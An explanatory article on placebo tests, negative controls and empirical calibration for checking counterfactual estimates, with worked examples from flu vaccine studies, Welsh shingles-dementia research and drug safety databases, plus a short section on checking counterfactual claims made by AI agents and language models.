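# Placebo tests, negative controls and falsification checks on counterfactual estimates

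## What a placebo test can show about an effect nobody observes

A counterfactual estimate is an estimate of what would have happened to the same people or places if a treatment, policy or event had been different. Anyone who claims that a vaccine prevented deaths, or that a training course raised wages, relies on one. Nobody can compare such an estimate with the truth, because the alternative never happened. Researchers therefore check the method by running it on a case where they already know the right answer, usually "no effect", and seeing whether they get that answer. Any check of this sort that could show an assumption to be false is a falsification test. Social scientists mostly call theirs placebo tests, and epidemiologists call them negative controls.

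Language models now make counterfactual claims too. An overseer, the person or system that must decide whether to rely on an AI's answer, is in much the same position as the reader of a policy study, because neither can observe what would have happened.

### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment as the difference between two potential outcomes for the same person, the one that would follow the treatment and the one that would follow the alternative. The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who would live four more years on a standard treatment and one more year after a new surgery, so the effect of surgery is minus three years. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors never learn how long she would have lived after surgery.

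Three invented patients turn Joyce's case into a small study.

| Patient | Years with surgery | Years with standard treatment | Effect of surgery | Treatment received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joyce | 1 | 4 | −3 | Standard |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | +1 | Standard |
| Carla | 7 | 9 | −2 | Surgery |
| David | 9 | 9 | 0 | Surgery |

Surgery shortens these patients' lives by a year on average, but the surgeons operated on the healthier patients. The hospital's records hold only one survival time per patient: 4, 4, 7 and 9 years. The surgery patients lived eight years on average and the others four, so an analyst who compares the two groups concludes that surgery adds four years. That estimate is five years too high because health is a confounder, a cause of both the treatment and the outcome.

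Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, described the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference: nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. A fourth-grader can spend the year on a new arithmetic programme or on the old one, but not both. Holland argues that even someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on is only assuming that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, and would start to doubt this if the light had been going on and off by itself beforehand.

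Holland describes two ways around the problem. Laboratory scientists often assume that equipment would behave today as it did yesterday, so they can use yesterday's reading in place of the missing one. Statisticians estimate an average effect instead of individual effects, taking the treated average from some people and the untreated average from others. Both methods depend on assumptions that Holland calls untestable.

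An identifying assumption is a condition that must hold for a method's estimate to equal the true effect. In the hospital example, the assumption is that the surgery patients would have lived as long on average under the standard treatment as the patients who received it. The full table shows that this is false, since the averages are nine years and four, but the analyst does not have that table. Random assignment makes the condition true on average. Without it, researchers rely on another condition, for instance that two groups of counties would have followed parallel trends if one of them had not changed its law.

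### Running the method where the answer is zero

Suppose the hospital also recorded how many nights each patient spent on its wards in the year before treatment: 12 for Joyce, 10 for Ben, 3 for Carla and 1 for David. The analyst runs the same comparison on these numbers and estimates that surgery reduced the previous year's hospital stays by nine nights. Surgery cannot have affected stays that came before it, so either the groups differed from the start or, with only four patients, chance produced the gap.

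The textbook chapter *Placebo Tests* defines a placebo test as estimating the effect of the treatment on an outcome where the true effect is known to be zero. Its standard example is an outcome measured before the treatment, which works only under a condition the chapter calls no anticipation. If people who expect a cash transfer next year start borrowing this year, for example, the treatment affects an earlier outcome.

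*Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, by Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023), defines a placebo test more broadly, as a check for an association that should be absent if a study's assumptions hold and might be present if they fail. The researcher repeats the main analysis with a different outcome, treatment or population. The paper illustrates all three with a study by Peisakhin and Rozenas of the 2014 election in Ukraine. Transmitters in southwest Russia were sending pro-Russian news across the border, and precincts with a stronger news signal gave more votes to pro-Russian parties. However, those precincts may have leaned towards Russia anyway.

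- Placebo outcome: the researchers replaced the vote with characteristics that precincts had before the broadcasts, such as the share of Russian speakers.
- Placebo treatment: they replaced the news signal with the signal of Russian sports channels, on the view that sport does not change votes.
- Placebo population: they repeated the analysis among Ukrainians with satellite television, who did not depend on the terrestrial signal.

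*Supporting Information for “Placebo Tests for Causal Inference”* lists 110 placebo tests from four leading political science journals between 2009 and 2018. Of these, 64 changed the outcome, 34 the treatment and 12 the population. *Nothing to see here?* (2018) searched highly ranked economics and finance journals from 2013 to 2017 and found tests of parallel trends in 293 papers and placebo tests in 143.

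Eggers and colleagues also sort tests by the kind of assumption they check. All three Ukrainian tests check bias assumptions, which keep an estimate centred on the true effect. Other tests check distributional assumptions, which concern how much an estimate varies by chance and therefore whether its standard error is right.

Their example of a distributional test is Fowler and Hall's reanalysis of Achen and Bartels's claim that shark attacks cost Woodrow Wilson votes in New Jersey's beach counties in 1916. Achen and Bartels had put the probability of so large a drop arising by chance at about 1%. Fowler and Hall repeated the analysis across coastal states and elections from 1872 to 2012, in 593 combinations of state and year without a shark attack. They found a "significant" effect in 27% of these cases, where 5% would be expected, and an estimate larger than New Jersey's in 32%. Voting in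 coastal and inland counties evidently diverges for many reasons, and far more often than the original calculation allowed. Applying this result to 1916 assumes that such divergence was as common then, but it may have been more common in the late twentieth century.

### What makes a placebo test informative

Any estimate is the sum of three parts:

estimate = true effect + bias + sampling error

The hospital estimate of four years was the sum of a true effect of minus one and a bias of five. A placebo estimate has the same three parts, and a test for bias removes the true effect while keeping the bias. Eggers and colleagues therefore require that the true effect in the placebo analysis be zero, and that the placebo estimate be biased if the main estimate is. In epidemiology, U-comparability is a version of the second condition for unmeasured confounders. Conversely, the placebo analysis must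 not introduce a bias of its own, or sound studies will fail the test.

These tests rest on assumptions that the data alone do not establish. Researchers have found that sport affects politics in other settings, so the sports signal may not be a true placebo. Another study in the catalogue examines whether the end of an American ban on assault weapons raised gun murders in nearby Mexican towns. It uses suicides and accidents as placebo outcomes, but easier access to guns could plausibly change both. The satellite owners in Ukraine may be richer and more mobile than their neighbours. If old cultural ties to Russia matter less to such people, a bias that distorts the main estimate could be too weak among them for the test to detect.

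Some common tests fail the second condition almost entirely. In a regression discontinuity design, researchers compare people just above and just below a threshold, such as the score that qualifies a student for a scholarship. Many then repeat the analysis at "fake" thresholds and report finding no effect there. But the usual concern is that people manipulate their scores to get over the real threshold, and nobody has a reason to do that around a fake one. Such tests therefore provide no evidence about manipulation, though according to Eggers and colleagues, they may reveal something about the estimation procedure if researchers run many of them.

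The conditions do not require the two biases to be equal. If a researcher could assume they were, it would be better to subtract the placebo estimate from the main one and remove the bias, which is the idea behind difference-in-differences. Similarly, a researcher could control for the share of Russian speakers instead of testing with it. Eggers and colleagues concede that controlling is often more appealing. They defend the test because holding a variable back gives some evidence on whether the other controls were enough, and because a variable that does not affect the outcome can reveal a hidden confounder even though it is useless as a control.

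### How much a pass should change anyone's mind

A placebo test fails when it shows a statistically significant effect where there should be none. Its size is the probability that it fails even though the study is sound, conventionally 5%. Its power is the probability that it fails when the study has a bias of a given magnitude. A test is informative only if its power exceeds its size.

Take 200 studies, of which 100 are sound and 100 biased, so that the prior probability of a sound study is 50%. At a size of 5%, 95 of the sound studies pass. If power is 50%, then 50 of the biased ones pass as well, and a study picked from those that passed is sound with probability 95/145, or about 66%. If power is 90%, only 10 biased studies get through, and the figure is 95/105, about 90%. In general:

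P(sound given a pass) = prior × (1 − size) / [prior × (1 − size) + (1 − prior) × (1 − power)]

| Power | Belief that the study is sound after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 5% |

A failed placebo test is more informative than a passed one. At 50% power, a failure is strong evidence against the design, while a pass raises a reader's probability that the design is sound from one half to about two thirds. At 10% power, a pass is almost no evidence, though it would look the same in a published article as a pass at 90% power.

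What a reader should believe after a placebo test also depends on the prior. A reader who gives a study only a 20% chance of being sound should raise that to about 70% after it passes a test with 90% power. *Placebo Tests* questions whether testing a well-run randomised trial is of much use, since one test in twenty will fail by chance. A reader who is 99% sure that such a trial is sound should still be about 85% sure after it fails a test with 90% power.

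Eggers and colleagues treat this calculation as a guide to reasoning and do not expect anyone to fill in the numbers for a real study. The researcher sets the test's size, but its power depends on which bias one has in mind and how large it is. A test with 90% power against a large bias may have very little against one half as big. They say that researchers tend to present null results as validation even when a test is severely underpowered. Economists' tests for diverging trends before a policy have often been underpowered too. One study in their catalogue, on whether democracies adopt a certain climate policy, used less politically attractive policies as placebo outcomes. Few countries adopted those policies, so the estimates were imprecise. In one of the tests, the placebo effect was larger than the effect in the main analysis, but its standard error was so large that the test still "passed".

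Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, proposed reversing the burden of proof. The researcher would start from the hypothesis that the data are inconsistent with a valid design and would have to produce evidence against it, so an imprecise test would no longer pass by default. Eggers and colleagues find this a reasonable defence against misreading, but point out that an imprecise test provides little information whichever hypothesis the researcher starts from. Reversing the burden could also replace the current temptation to search for nonsignificant results with a temptation to search for significant ones. A researcher who tries several placebo outcomes and reports only the nonsignificant ones has in effect lowered the power of the test by an amount readers cannot see.

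### Why passes do not always add up

Passing three placebo tests is sometimes much stronger evidence that a study is sound than passing one. If each test has 50% power and the tests are independent, about 86 of the 100 sound studies pass all three, but only 12 or 13 of the biased ones do. The probability that a passing study is sound rises from 66% after the first test to 87% after the third. Eggers and colleagues also multiply pass probabilities across a set of tests, and they say that this assumes independence.

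Suppose instead that 50 of the 100 biased studies have a bias that none of the tests can detect. Those 50 pass the placebo tests as often as sound studies do. More tests will weed out the other 50 biased studies but will never separate the 50 with the hidden bias from the 100 sound ones, so belief that a study is sound cannot rise above two thirds, however many tests the researcher runs.

In the Ukrainian case, this could happen if a pro-Russian party had sent its canvassers mainly to precincts with good reception of Russian news in the last weeks of the campaign. No figure from before the campaign would reveal this, whether the share of Russian speakers, past election results or incomes, so a table with twenty such variables would amount to one test. A second test helps to the extent that it could detect a problem the first would miss.

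### Three kinds of counterfactual claim from an AI

The first kind is an estimate computed from data. An AI analyst, a language model agent with data and tools, chooses a method, writes the code and returns an estimated effect. This is closest to the ordinary case because the overseer can give the same agent data with no effect in them. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did so with randomised experiments in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, and *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes a test with a made-up treatment column. Reading the agent's report is a poor substitute for such a test. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents given different personas reached different, often opposing conclusions from the same data and question. Independent AI reviewers still passed 86% of the reports on their methods, and a majority of human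 experts passed 78%.

A second kind of claim comes from a simulated experiment, in which a language model plays the participants under each condition. For *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had a model answer a Bank of England survey as a series of invented households, with and without recent price figures in the prompt. They noted that the same simulated subject can always be observed under any treatment, which would avoid Holland's problem for simulated subjects. Drawing conclusions about people requires a further identifying assumption, that the model's answers shift as a real household's would, and Anesti and colleagues say that such results always need empirical validation. The simulated subject also may not stay the same across conditions, since *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that identical personas can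 drift apart once the treatment enters the prompt.

Checking whether simulated answers look human does not show whether the estimated treatment effects are accurate. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared simulations with real experiments on climate-related messages and policies whose effects were known. Language models that matched simpler trained baselines on realism made errors about twice as large as the baselines did when estimating treatment effects. In the terms of Eggers and colleagues, a realism check does not reproduce the error in the main estimate, so it can pass even when that estimate is badly off.

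The third kind is a model's direct verbal answer to a question about what would have happened without a policy. There may be no dataset or code to rerun, and often there is no agreed answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. They scored the causal reasoning because no single outcome could count as correct. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 65 out of 100. Even an answer with a high score would only be shown to be coherent and could still be wrong.

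*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) asked four models about 40 policies whose effects researchers had already estimated with credible methods, so the models' answers could be checked. Over 8,000 trials, the models were right 80% of the time, and the best, GPT-5.2, was right 96% of the time. The errors clustered in particular cases. When a daycare centre began to fine parents for late pickup, lateness went up, and the models got this right in only 39% of trials. The paper also tested the simplest check an overseer has, which is to ask again. A majority vote over ten repetitions raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because a model that was wrong about a case tended to give the same wrong answer each time.

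## Vaccines and deaths: outcomes the treatment could not have changed

By 2006, many studies had found that older people vaccinated against flu were far less likely to die during the flu season than unvaccinated older people. These studies were observational, and people chose whether to be vaccinated, so the vaccinated may have been healthier to begin with. In *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, Lisa Jackson and colleagues (2006) checked for this by looking at deaths outside the flu season.

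The study followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over in Washington state during an eight-year period. The researchers calculated the relative risk of death (the risk among vaccinated people divided by the risk among unvaccinated people) before, during and after the flu seasons. A flu vaccine can prevent deaths only when flu is circulating, so if the two groups were otherwise alike, the relative risk should be close to 1 before the season, fall during it and return to about 1 afterwards.

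| Period | Relative risk of death (95% interval) | Relative risk of hospitalisation for pneumonia or flu (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During the season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After the season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

Vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die before flu season, when there was almost no flu for the vaccine to prevent, and 44% less likely to die during it. Jackson and colleagues concluded that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated, and that this bias was large enough to explain all of the apparent benefit during the season.

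People in their last weeks of life are unlikely to get a flu jab in October, so deaths in the following weeks occur mostly among the unvaccinated. The two groups become more alike as the sickest people die, which would explain why the relative risk climbs towards 1 over the winter without a dip in the middle. If the bias faded evenly, the in-season figure would be about halfway between 0.39 and 0.74, at roughly 0.55, and it was 0.56. For hospitalisation, the halfway point is 0.83 and the actual figure was 0.82. The bias may not have faded evenly, so the vaccine could still have had a modest benefit, but it is unlikely to have halved deaths.

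When Jackson and colleagues adjusted for the illnesses in patients' medical records, the estimates got worse, moving further from 1 in all three periods. One possible reason is that people with a diagnosed illness see doctors more often and so are offered the vaccine, while the frailty that keeps others at home goes unrecorded. In *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases*, a study of about 140,000 older people in Manitoba, the vaccine also appeared to work better before the season than during it, and adjustment again increased its apparent effectiveness.

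A flu vaccine also cannot prevent more deaths than flu causes. In *Influenza vaccination and mortality*, a study of older Californians from 1996 to 2005, excess mortality while flu was circulating averaged 7.8%, and 63% of people were vaccinated. If the vaccine had worked perfectly, all the extra deaths would have fallen on the other 37%, raising their mortality by about 21% (7.8 divided by 0.37). Vaccinated people would then have been about 17% less likely to die than unvaccinated people, so an estimated reduction of 44% must be mostly bias.

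Even so, *Effectiveness of influenza vaccine in the community-dwelling elderly*, a large 2007 study covering ten flu seasons, reported that vaccinated people were half as likely to die. As a negative control, its researchers compared the groups' hospital visits in the summer and found no difference, according to Science News' *Fueling a Flu Debate*. But the study's most striking claim was about deaths, which this check did not examine. In Jackson's data, the relative risk of hospitalisation after the season was also statistically indistinguishable from 1, yet vaccinated people were still 26% less likely to die during that period.

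### What a control has to share with the real comparison

Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen set out the logic of these checks in *Negative Controls* (2010). *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) credits that paper with popularising the term in epidemiology. The 2010 paper took the idea from laboratory scientists, who rerun an experiment without its active ingredient, or measure something the ingredient cannot change, to see whether they still get a result.

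Epidemiologists usually explain the logic with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may affect the second. Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology*, draw one for flu vaccination. It has five variables:

| Variable | Role | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|
| U: health-seeking behaviour | Unmeasured confounder | A, Y, W and Z |
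| A: flu vaccination | Treatment | Y |
| Y: hospitalisation for flu | Outcome | None |
| W: hospitalisation for injury | Negative control outcome | None |
| Z: annual wellness visits | Negative control exposure | None, or A |

A negative control outcome is a variable that the treatment does not affect. The diagram has no arrow from vaccination to injuries, so any association between them can only come from U. Jackson and colleagues ran this check too and, as Shi and colleagues report, found that vaccinated people had a relative risk of injury hospitalisation of 0.83 (interval 0.75 to 0.91), despite the attempts to control for confounding. Studies of sigmoidoscopy, a bowel examination that reaches only the lower colon, have used a similar control. They test whether people who had the examination were also less likely to die of tumours higher up, beyond the instrument's reach.

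A negative control exposure works the other way round: it is a variable that does not affect the outcome. Suppose researchers want to know whether air pollution sends people to hospital with asthma. Tomorrow's pollution cannot affect today's admissions, so they can add it to their model:

log(expected admissions today) = a + b × pollution today + c × measured confounders + d × pollution tomorrow

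If d is clearly different from zero, some unmeasured factor, perhaps the weather, is probably linked to both pollution and asthma. The model must include today's pollution because bad air tends to last for days, so tomorrow's level would otherwise act as a stand-in for today's. The test also assumes that today's admissions do not affect tomorrow's pollution. This assumption is safe here but would not be if the exposure were a drug, because people often take a drug tomorrow because they fell ill today.

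Both kinds of control rely on U-comparability, which requires the unmeasured confounders of the treatment and the outcome to be the same ones that could link the negative control to the treatment or outcome.

| | Control is U-comparable | Control is not U-comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Evidence that confounding affects the main estimate | The control may have its own confounders, and the main estimate could still be sound |
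| No association | No sign of confounding, which is reassuring if the test had enough power | Little or no information |

Suppose vaccinated people are more likely to live in care homes with handrails. They would have fewer injuries, so injury, the control outcome, would be associated with vaccination even if care homes made no difference to flu. Researchers might instead choose appendicitis as the control. If it is equally common in frail and robust people, it will show no association with vaccination, however badly frailty distorts the flu estimate.

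Researchers have to argue from what they know about the subject that a negative control shares the biases of the main comparison, and few do. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of the papers, or about eight, explained why the control should share those biases, and over 40% did not specify which type of bias the control was meant to detect.

### Controls that mislead

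Even if a control shares all but one of the important confounders, a null result does not rule out bias from the remaining one. Injuries, for instance, may reflect how careful people are about their health but not whether they are dying, because someone who cannot leave their bed has few chances to fall. Biases can also cancel out. If frail people fall more often but bedridden people fall less often, vaccinated and unvaccinated groups could have similar injury rates while differing greatly in their risk of death.

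*Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) points out that a small bias in the control can accompany a large bias in the main estimate. If a confounder changes the risk of death ten times as much as the risk of injury, a 3% gap in injuries would correspond to a gap of about 30% in deaths. Even a study with high power to detect bias in the control may have little power to detect bias in the main estimate. An association between the treatment and the control outcome doesn't prove confounding, since measurement error, missing data or the way people entered the study could also produce it.

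Sometimes the treatment does affect the control. In the debate over flu vaccines, Hak and colleagues argued that some flu circulates in the months around the season, so the vaccine may prevent deaths then too. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, counters with a study by Wong and colleagues, in which the apparent off-season benefit disappeared after they used an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts who gets vaccinated but has no other effect on health. Hak's explanation also fits poorly with Jackson's figures. If the vaccine were preventing deaths from a small amount of flu before the season, the benefit should be weaker then than during the season, but the apparent benefit was stronger.

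Injuries are not a perfect control either, because flu can make an older person weak enough to fall, so a vaccine that prevents flu would also prevent some injuries. This weakens a failed test as evidence of bias more than it weakens a passed test as evidence against it. Shi and colleagues note that a control exposure that affects the outcome and shares its confounders can still support a causal reading if it shows no association, since a real effect and a bias could both be present only if they cancelled out.

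### Removing the bias with two controls

Subtracting the injury estimate from the flu estimate, as in difference-in-differences, would remove the bias only if health-seeking behaviour changed both outcomes by the same amount. Proximal causal inference uses a second control to find out how the two amounts compare. It treats both controls as proxies, or indirect measurements, of the confounder.

Shi and colleagues explain the method with a linear model. Suppose an analyst runs one regression for flu admissions and another for injury admissions, each on vaccination and wellness visits together, and gets these invented results per 1,000 people:

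| Outcome | Difference associated with vaccination | Difference associated with wellness visits |
|---|---|---|
| Flu admissions | −10 | −4 |
| Injury admissions | −3 | −2 |

Wellness visits prevent neither flu nor injuries in this example, so the differences in the right-hand column are entirely due to health-seeking behaviour. That behaviour changes flu admissions twice as much as injury admissions (−4 against −2). Vaccination does not prevent injuries either, so the three fewer injury admissions among the vaccinated are also due to health-seeking behaviour. The same behaviour therefore accounts for twice as many, or six, of the ten fewer flu admissions per 1,000 people, and the vaccine prevented the other four. Subtracting three from ten, without doubling the three first, would have overstated the vaccine's effect as seven.

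In general, where A stands for the coefficient on vaccination and Z for the coefficient on wellness visits:

effect = A(flu) − A(injury) × Z(flu) / Z(injury)

The method does not require the linear model, but it does require suitable controls. The unmeasured confounder must account for all the remaining confounding, and both controls must be related to it. The vaccine must not affect injuries, and wellness visits must not affect either outcome. The controls must also be detailed enough to capture the confounder's variation. With categorical variables, each control needs at least as many categories as the confounder, so two yes/no controls cannot correct for a confounder with three levels.

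Small errors can matter a great deal. If chance changed the −2 in the table to −1, the formula would put the bias at 12 and the vaccine would appear to cause two extra flu admissions. If the vaccine really prevented one of the three injuries, the bias would be four and the vaccine would have prevented six admissions, but the formula would still put the number prevented at four. Penning de Vries and Groenwold studied a version of the method for yes/no variables and found that, when its assumptions fail, the corrected estimate can be considerably further from the truth than one that ignores unmeasured confounding. They suggest that researchers may sometimes do better to make weaker assumptions and accept a range of possible effects.

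Suitable pairs of negative controls are not hard to find in principle. Air pollution researchers have paired future pollution with a past health outcome, and *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* applies the approach to vaccine studies that compare patients who test positive for a disease with those who test negative. Drug safety researchers have instead used dozens of controls at once to estimate how large the bias tends to be.

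### Shingles vaccination and dementia in Wales

People who choose to have a shingles vaccine may differ from those who don't in the same ways that people who choose a flu vaccine do. In Wales, however, eligibility depended on date of birth. When the programme started on 1 September 2013, people born on or after 2 September 1933 either qualified at once or became eligible later, and anyone older never did. *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia* (Eyting, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared people born just before and just after the birth-date cutoff. Only 0.01% of those born a week too early to qualify ever had the vaccine, compared with 47.2% of those born a week later. This is a regression discontinuity design that uses date of birth, which people can't change in order to qualify, instead of a test score.

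Over seven years, being eligible reduced the probability of a new dementia diagnosis by 1.3 percentage points. Fewer than half of those eligible were vaccinated, so the effect of vaccination itself must be larger. The researchers divided the drop in dementia diagnoses by the rise in vaccination, using a narrower range of birth dates, and estimated a reduction of 3.5 points, or about a fifth (95% interval 0.6 to 7.1 points). They had first tested the method on shingles itself, as a positive control, and found a 37% reduction, similar to the results of clinical trials.

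Confounding could distort this comparison only if something else relevant to dementia also changed abruptly at 2 September 1933. Eyting and colleagues looked for such a change in several ways:

- Other diseases: they repeated the analysis for the leading causes of death and ill health among people over 70, and for a standard list of chronic conditions. They generally found no effect.
- Other preventive care: people on either side of the cutoff were equally likely to have had flu and pneumococcal vaccines and to take statins.
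- Other birthdays: they moved the cutoff to 2 September in neighbouring years and found no significant effect on dementia.
- Earlier years: they compared the same birth cohorts over the seven years before the programme began and found no difference in dementia.
- Education: census data showed no jump in educational attainment at the cutoff.

Unlike the fake thresholds that Eggers and colleagues criticised, the fake birthdays in Wales address a plausible worry, that the early September cutoff matters for reasons other than the vaccine. If it also divided school years, for example, people born on either side might have had different educations, and the same jump in dementia should then appear in other birth years. This check would not detect an influence specific to 1933.

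Another concern is that the vaccine might reduce diagnoses of dementia without reducing dementia itself. People who avoid shingles see their doctor less, which gives the doctor fewer chances to notice memory problems. If this explained the result, diagnoses of other chronic diseases should have fallen too, but only those of rheumatological diseases did, and one exception among so many conditions could easily be chance. The vaccine also prevented shingles in only about 2.3% of recipients, which is too few to explain a fall of 3.5 percentage points in dementia diagnoses even if every prevented case would have led to a diagnosis.

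The clean results are only partly reassuring, because the checks could easily miss a large bias. The interval for the 1.3-point effect of eligibility runs from 0.2 to 2.7 points. A placebo test on dementia with about the same precision would detect a bias as large as the entire effect only about half the time, and a bias half that size about one time in six. The study is convincing mainly because it is hard to think of a reason why people born a week apart should differ, and less because the checks would have caught any such difference.

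Negative controls also cannot rule out that the main result is due to chance, a possibility Eyting and colleagues acknowledge. They looked for the effect again in death certificates from England and Wales and found that eligibility averted about one in 20 dementia deaths over nine years, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But England used almost the same rollout as Wales, so anything else that set people born after 2 September 1933 apart in both countries could have affected both results.

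Australia provides a better test of that possibility because it had a different cutoff. It began offering the vaccine free to people aged 70 to 79 on 1 November 2016, so those who had just turned 80 were ineligible. *Effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia occurrence* applied the same design to records from 65 Australian general practices. Xie, Eyting and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of herpes zoster vaccination at different stages of the disease*, report that the vaccine reduced new dementia diagnoses in both Australia and Wales. All of these studies come from the same research group and concern an older live vaccine, Zostavax, which the United Kingdom replaced in 2023.

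## Drug safety studies: measuring bias with many unrelated pairs

Even when a negative control reveals that a study is biased, it can be unclear how to respond. One study of childhood illnesses and later multiple sclerosis included three controls that its researchers did not believe could cause the disease: a broken arm, a concussion and the removal of the tonsils. Two of the three had a statistically significant association with it. *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies in observational healthcare data* (Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2018) lists three possible responses: rejecting the whole study, trusting only effects larger than those estimated for the controls (as the study's researchers did), or attributing the two associations to chance.

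Three controls give little basis for choosing between these. Schuemie and other members of the research network OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics) therefore use dozens, each pairing a drug with an illness they believe to be unrelated to it, and run the same study design on every pair. If the design were unbiased, the estimates would scatter around "no effect" only as much as chance allows. Any extra scatter, or a shift to one side, measures the design's systematic error, which is the part of the error that does not shrink as the database grows.

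### False alarms from unrelated drugs

For *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) repeated three published analyses on American health records. One concerned isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, and acute liver injury. The other two concerned bleeding in the upper gut and a class of antidepressants, from which they picked sertraline. Each analysis used a different design:

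- Cohort: they compared patients taking isoniazid with tuberculosis patients taking other drugs, adjusting for thousands of recorded characteristics.
- Case-control: they compared the prescriptions of people who had bled with those of people of the same age and sex who had not.
- Self-controlled case series: they compared each patient's rate of bleeding while taking the drug with the same patient's rate at other times.

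For each problem, they then looked for drugs that do not cause it. A drug qualified if its official label did not list the problem, a reference book on drug-induced diseases did not name the drug as a cause, and a literature search found no study showing that it caused the problem. The databases held enough data on 34 such drugs for liver injury and 46 for bleeding.

At the usual 5% threshold, about two drugs in each set should have shown a significant effect by chance. The cohort design produced significant effects for 17 of 34 drugs. The case-control design produced them for 33 of 46, all apparently harmful. The self-controlled design also produced 33, though not the same ones. People who take any medicine tend to be sicker than people who take none, which may explain part of the upward bias. Six of the drugs treat ulcers or anaemia, so patients may have taken them because of a bleed or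 its causes. Removing those six reduced the case-control design's average bias only slightly.

### The model and the calibrated p-value

The calculation uses logarithms of relative risks or odds ratios, so "no effect" is 0 and a doubling is as far from 0 as a halving. Each estimate, y, is again the sum of the true effect, a bias and sampling error.

In the model, the bias comes from a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², and the sampling error comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation SE, the study's usual standard error. The design's average bias is m, and s measures how much the bias varies across pairs. An ordinary significance test assumes that m and s are both zero.

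For an unrelated pair the true effect is zero, so y should follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s² + SE². Schuemie and colleagues choose the values of m and s that make the whole set of control estimates most probable. Because the variance includes each control's standard error, an extreme estimate from a rarely prescribed drug does not inflate s much.

If the new drug also has no effect, and its bias comes from the same distribution, then its estimate should follow that distribution too. The calibrated p-value is the probability of an estimate at least as far from m:

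z = (y − m) / √(s² + SE²)

p = 2 × Φ(−|z|)

Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. For isoniazid, the odds ratio was 4.0 (95% interval 2.7 to 6.0), so y is 1.39 and the standard error is 0.20. The controls gave m = −0.05 and s = 0.54:

z = (1.39 + 0.05) / √(0.54² + 0.20²) = 1.44 / 0.58 ≈ 2.5

That corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. An ordinary test would divide 1.39 by 0.20 and get a z of nearly 7. Isoniazid still stands out, but far less than in the ordinary test.

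In the case-control design, sertraline had an odds ratio of 2.2, with an ordinary p-value below 0.001. But it does not stand out from the unrelated drugs, because m was 0.90, meaning the typical unrelated drug appeared to multiply the risk of bleeding by about 2.5.

| Design and drug | m | s | Significant controls before calibration | After | Drug's calibrated p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort, isoniazid | −0.05 | 0.54 | 17 of 34 | 2 of 34 | 0.01 |
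| Case-control, sertraline | 0.90 | 0.35 | 33 of 46 | 5 of 46 | 0.71 |
| Self-controlled, sertraline | 0.79 | 0.28 | 33 of 46 | 3 of 46 | 0.84 |

The researchers calibrated each control with a distribution estimated from all the other controls, so that they did not test the method on the data used to fit it.

The same quantities give a rough confidence interval, if one assumes that the bias does not depend on the size of the true effect:

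true effect = y − m ± 1.96 × √(s² + SE²)

Isoniazid's odds ratio becomes 4.2 (interval about 1.4 to 13), and sertraline's becomes 0.9 (interval 0.4 to 1.8). The sertraline result does not rule out harm, since the data are still compatible with an 80% increase in risk.

Once researchers have subtracted the average bias, a design is limited by how much its bias varies. Suppose a drug truly doubles the risk and the database is so large that SE is practically zero. Given the figures in the table, the calibrated test would detect the effect about 70% of the time in the self-controlled design, 50% in the case-control design and only 25% in the cohort design, even though the cohort design has almost no bias on average.

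In a large database, even small biases produce many false positives. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* (2026) tested 22 outcomes that stress should not affect. The typical error was about 6% in either direction, yet ten of the 22 outcomes were significant at a threshold of 0.00625. Chance alone would rarely produce even one. After calibration, none of the ten remained significant, and neither did any of the eight skin diseases.

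Schuemie and colleagues also applied their formula to estimates from the abstracts of 4,970 published articles. Before the correction, 82% of the estimates were statistically significant. Under the mildest bias they considered (m = 0, s = 0.25), 38% were, so they claim that at least 54% of significant findings would lose significance. With m and s both at 0.5, 14% of the estimates stayed significant.

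"At least" is too strong, because they assumed these biases without measuring them in each study. If s is 0.25, no relative risk between about 0.6 and 1.6 can be significant, however large the study, so this assumption alone makes much of the literature non-significant. Some designs have a much smaller s. In 2018 Schuemie and colleagues estimated it at about 0.05 for one carefully adjusted study.

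### Finding effects that exist

A method that always returned "no effect" would pass every negative control, with m and s both at zero. A method that shrank every effect towards zero, for instance because the records missed most of the illnesses a drug caused, would also pass. Showing that a method detects real effects requires positive controls.

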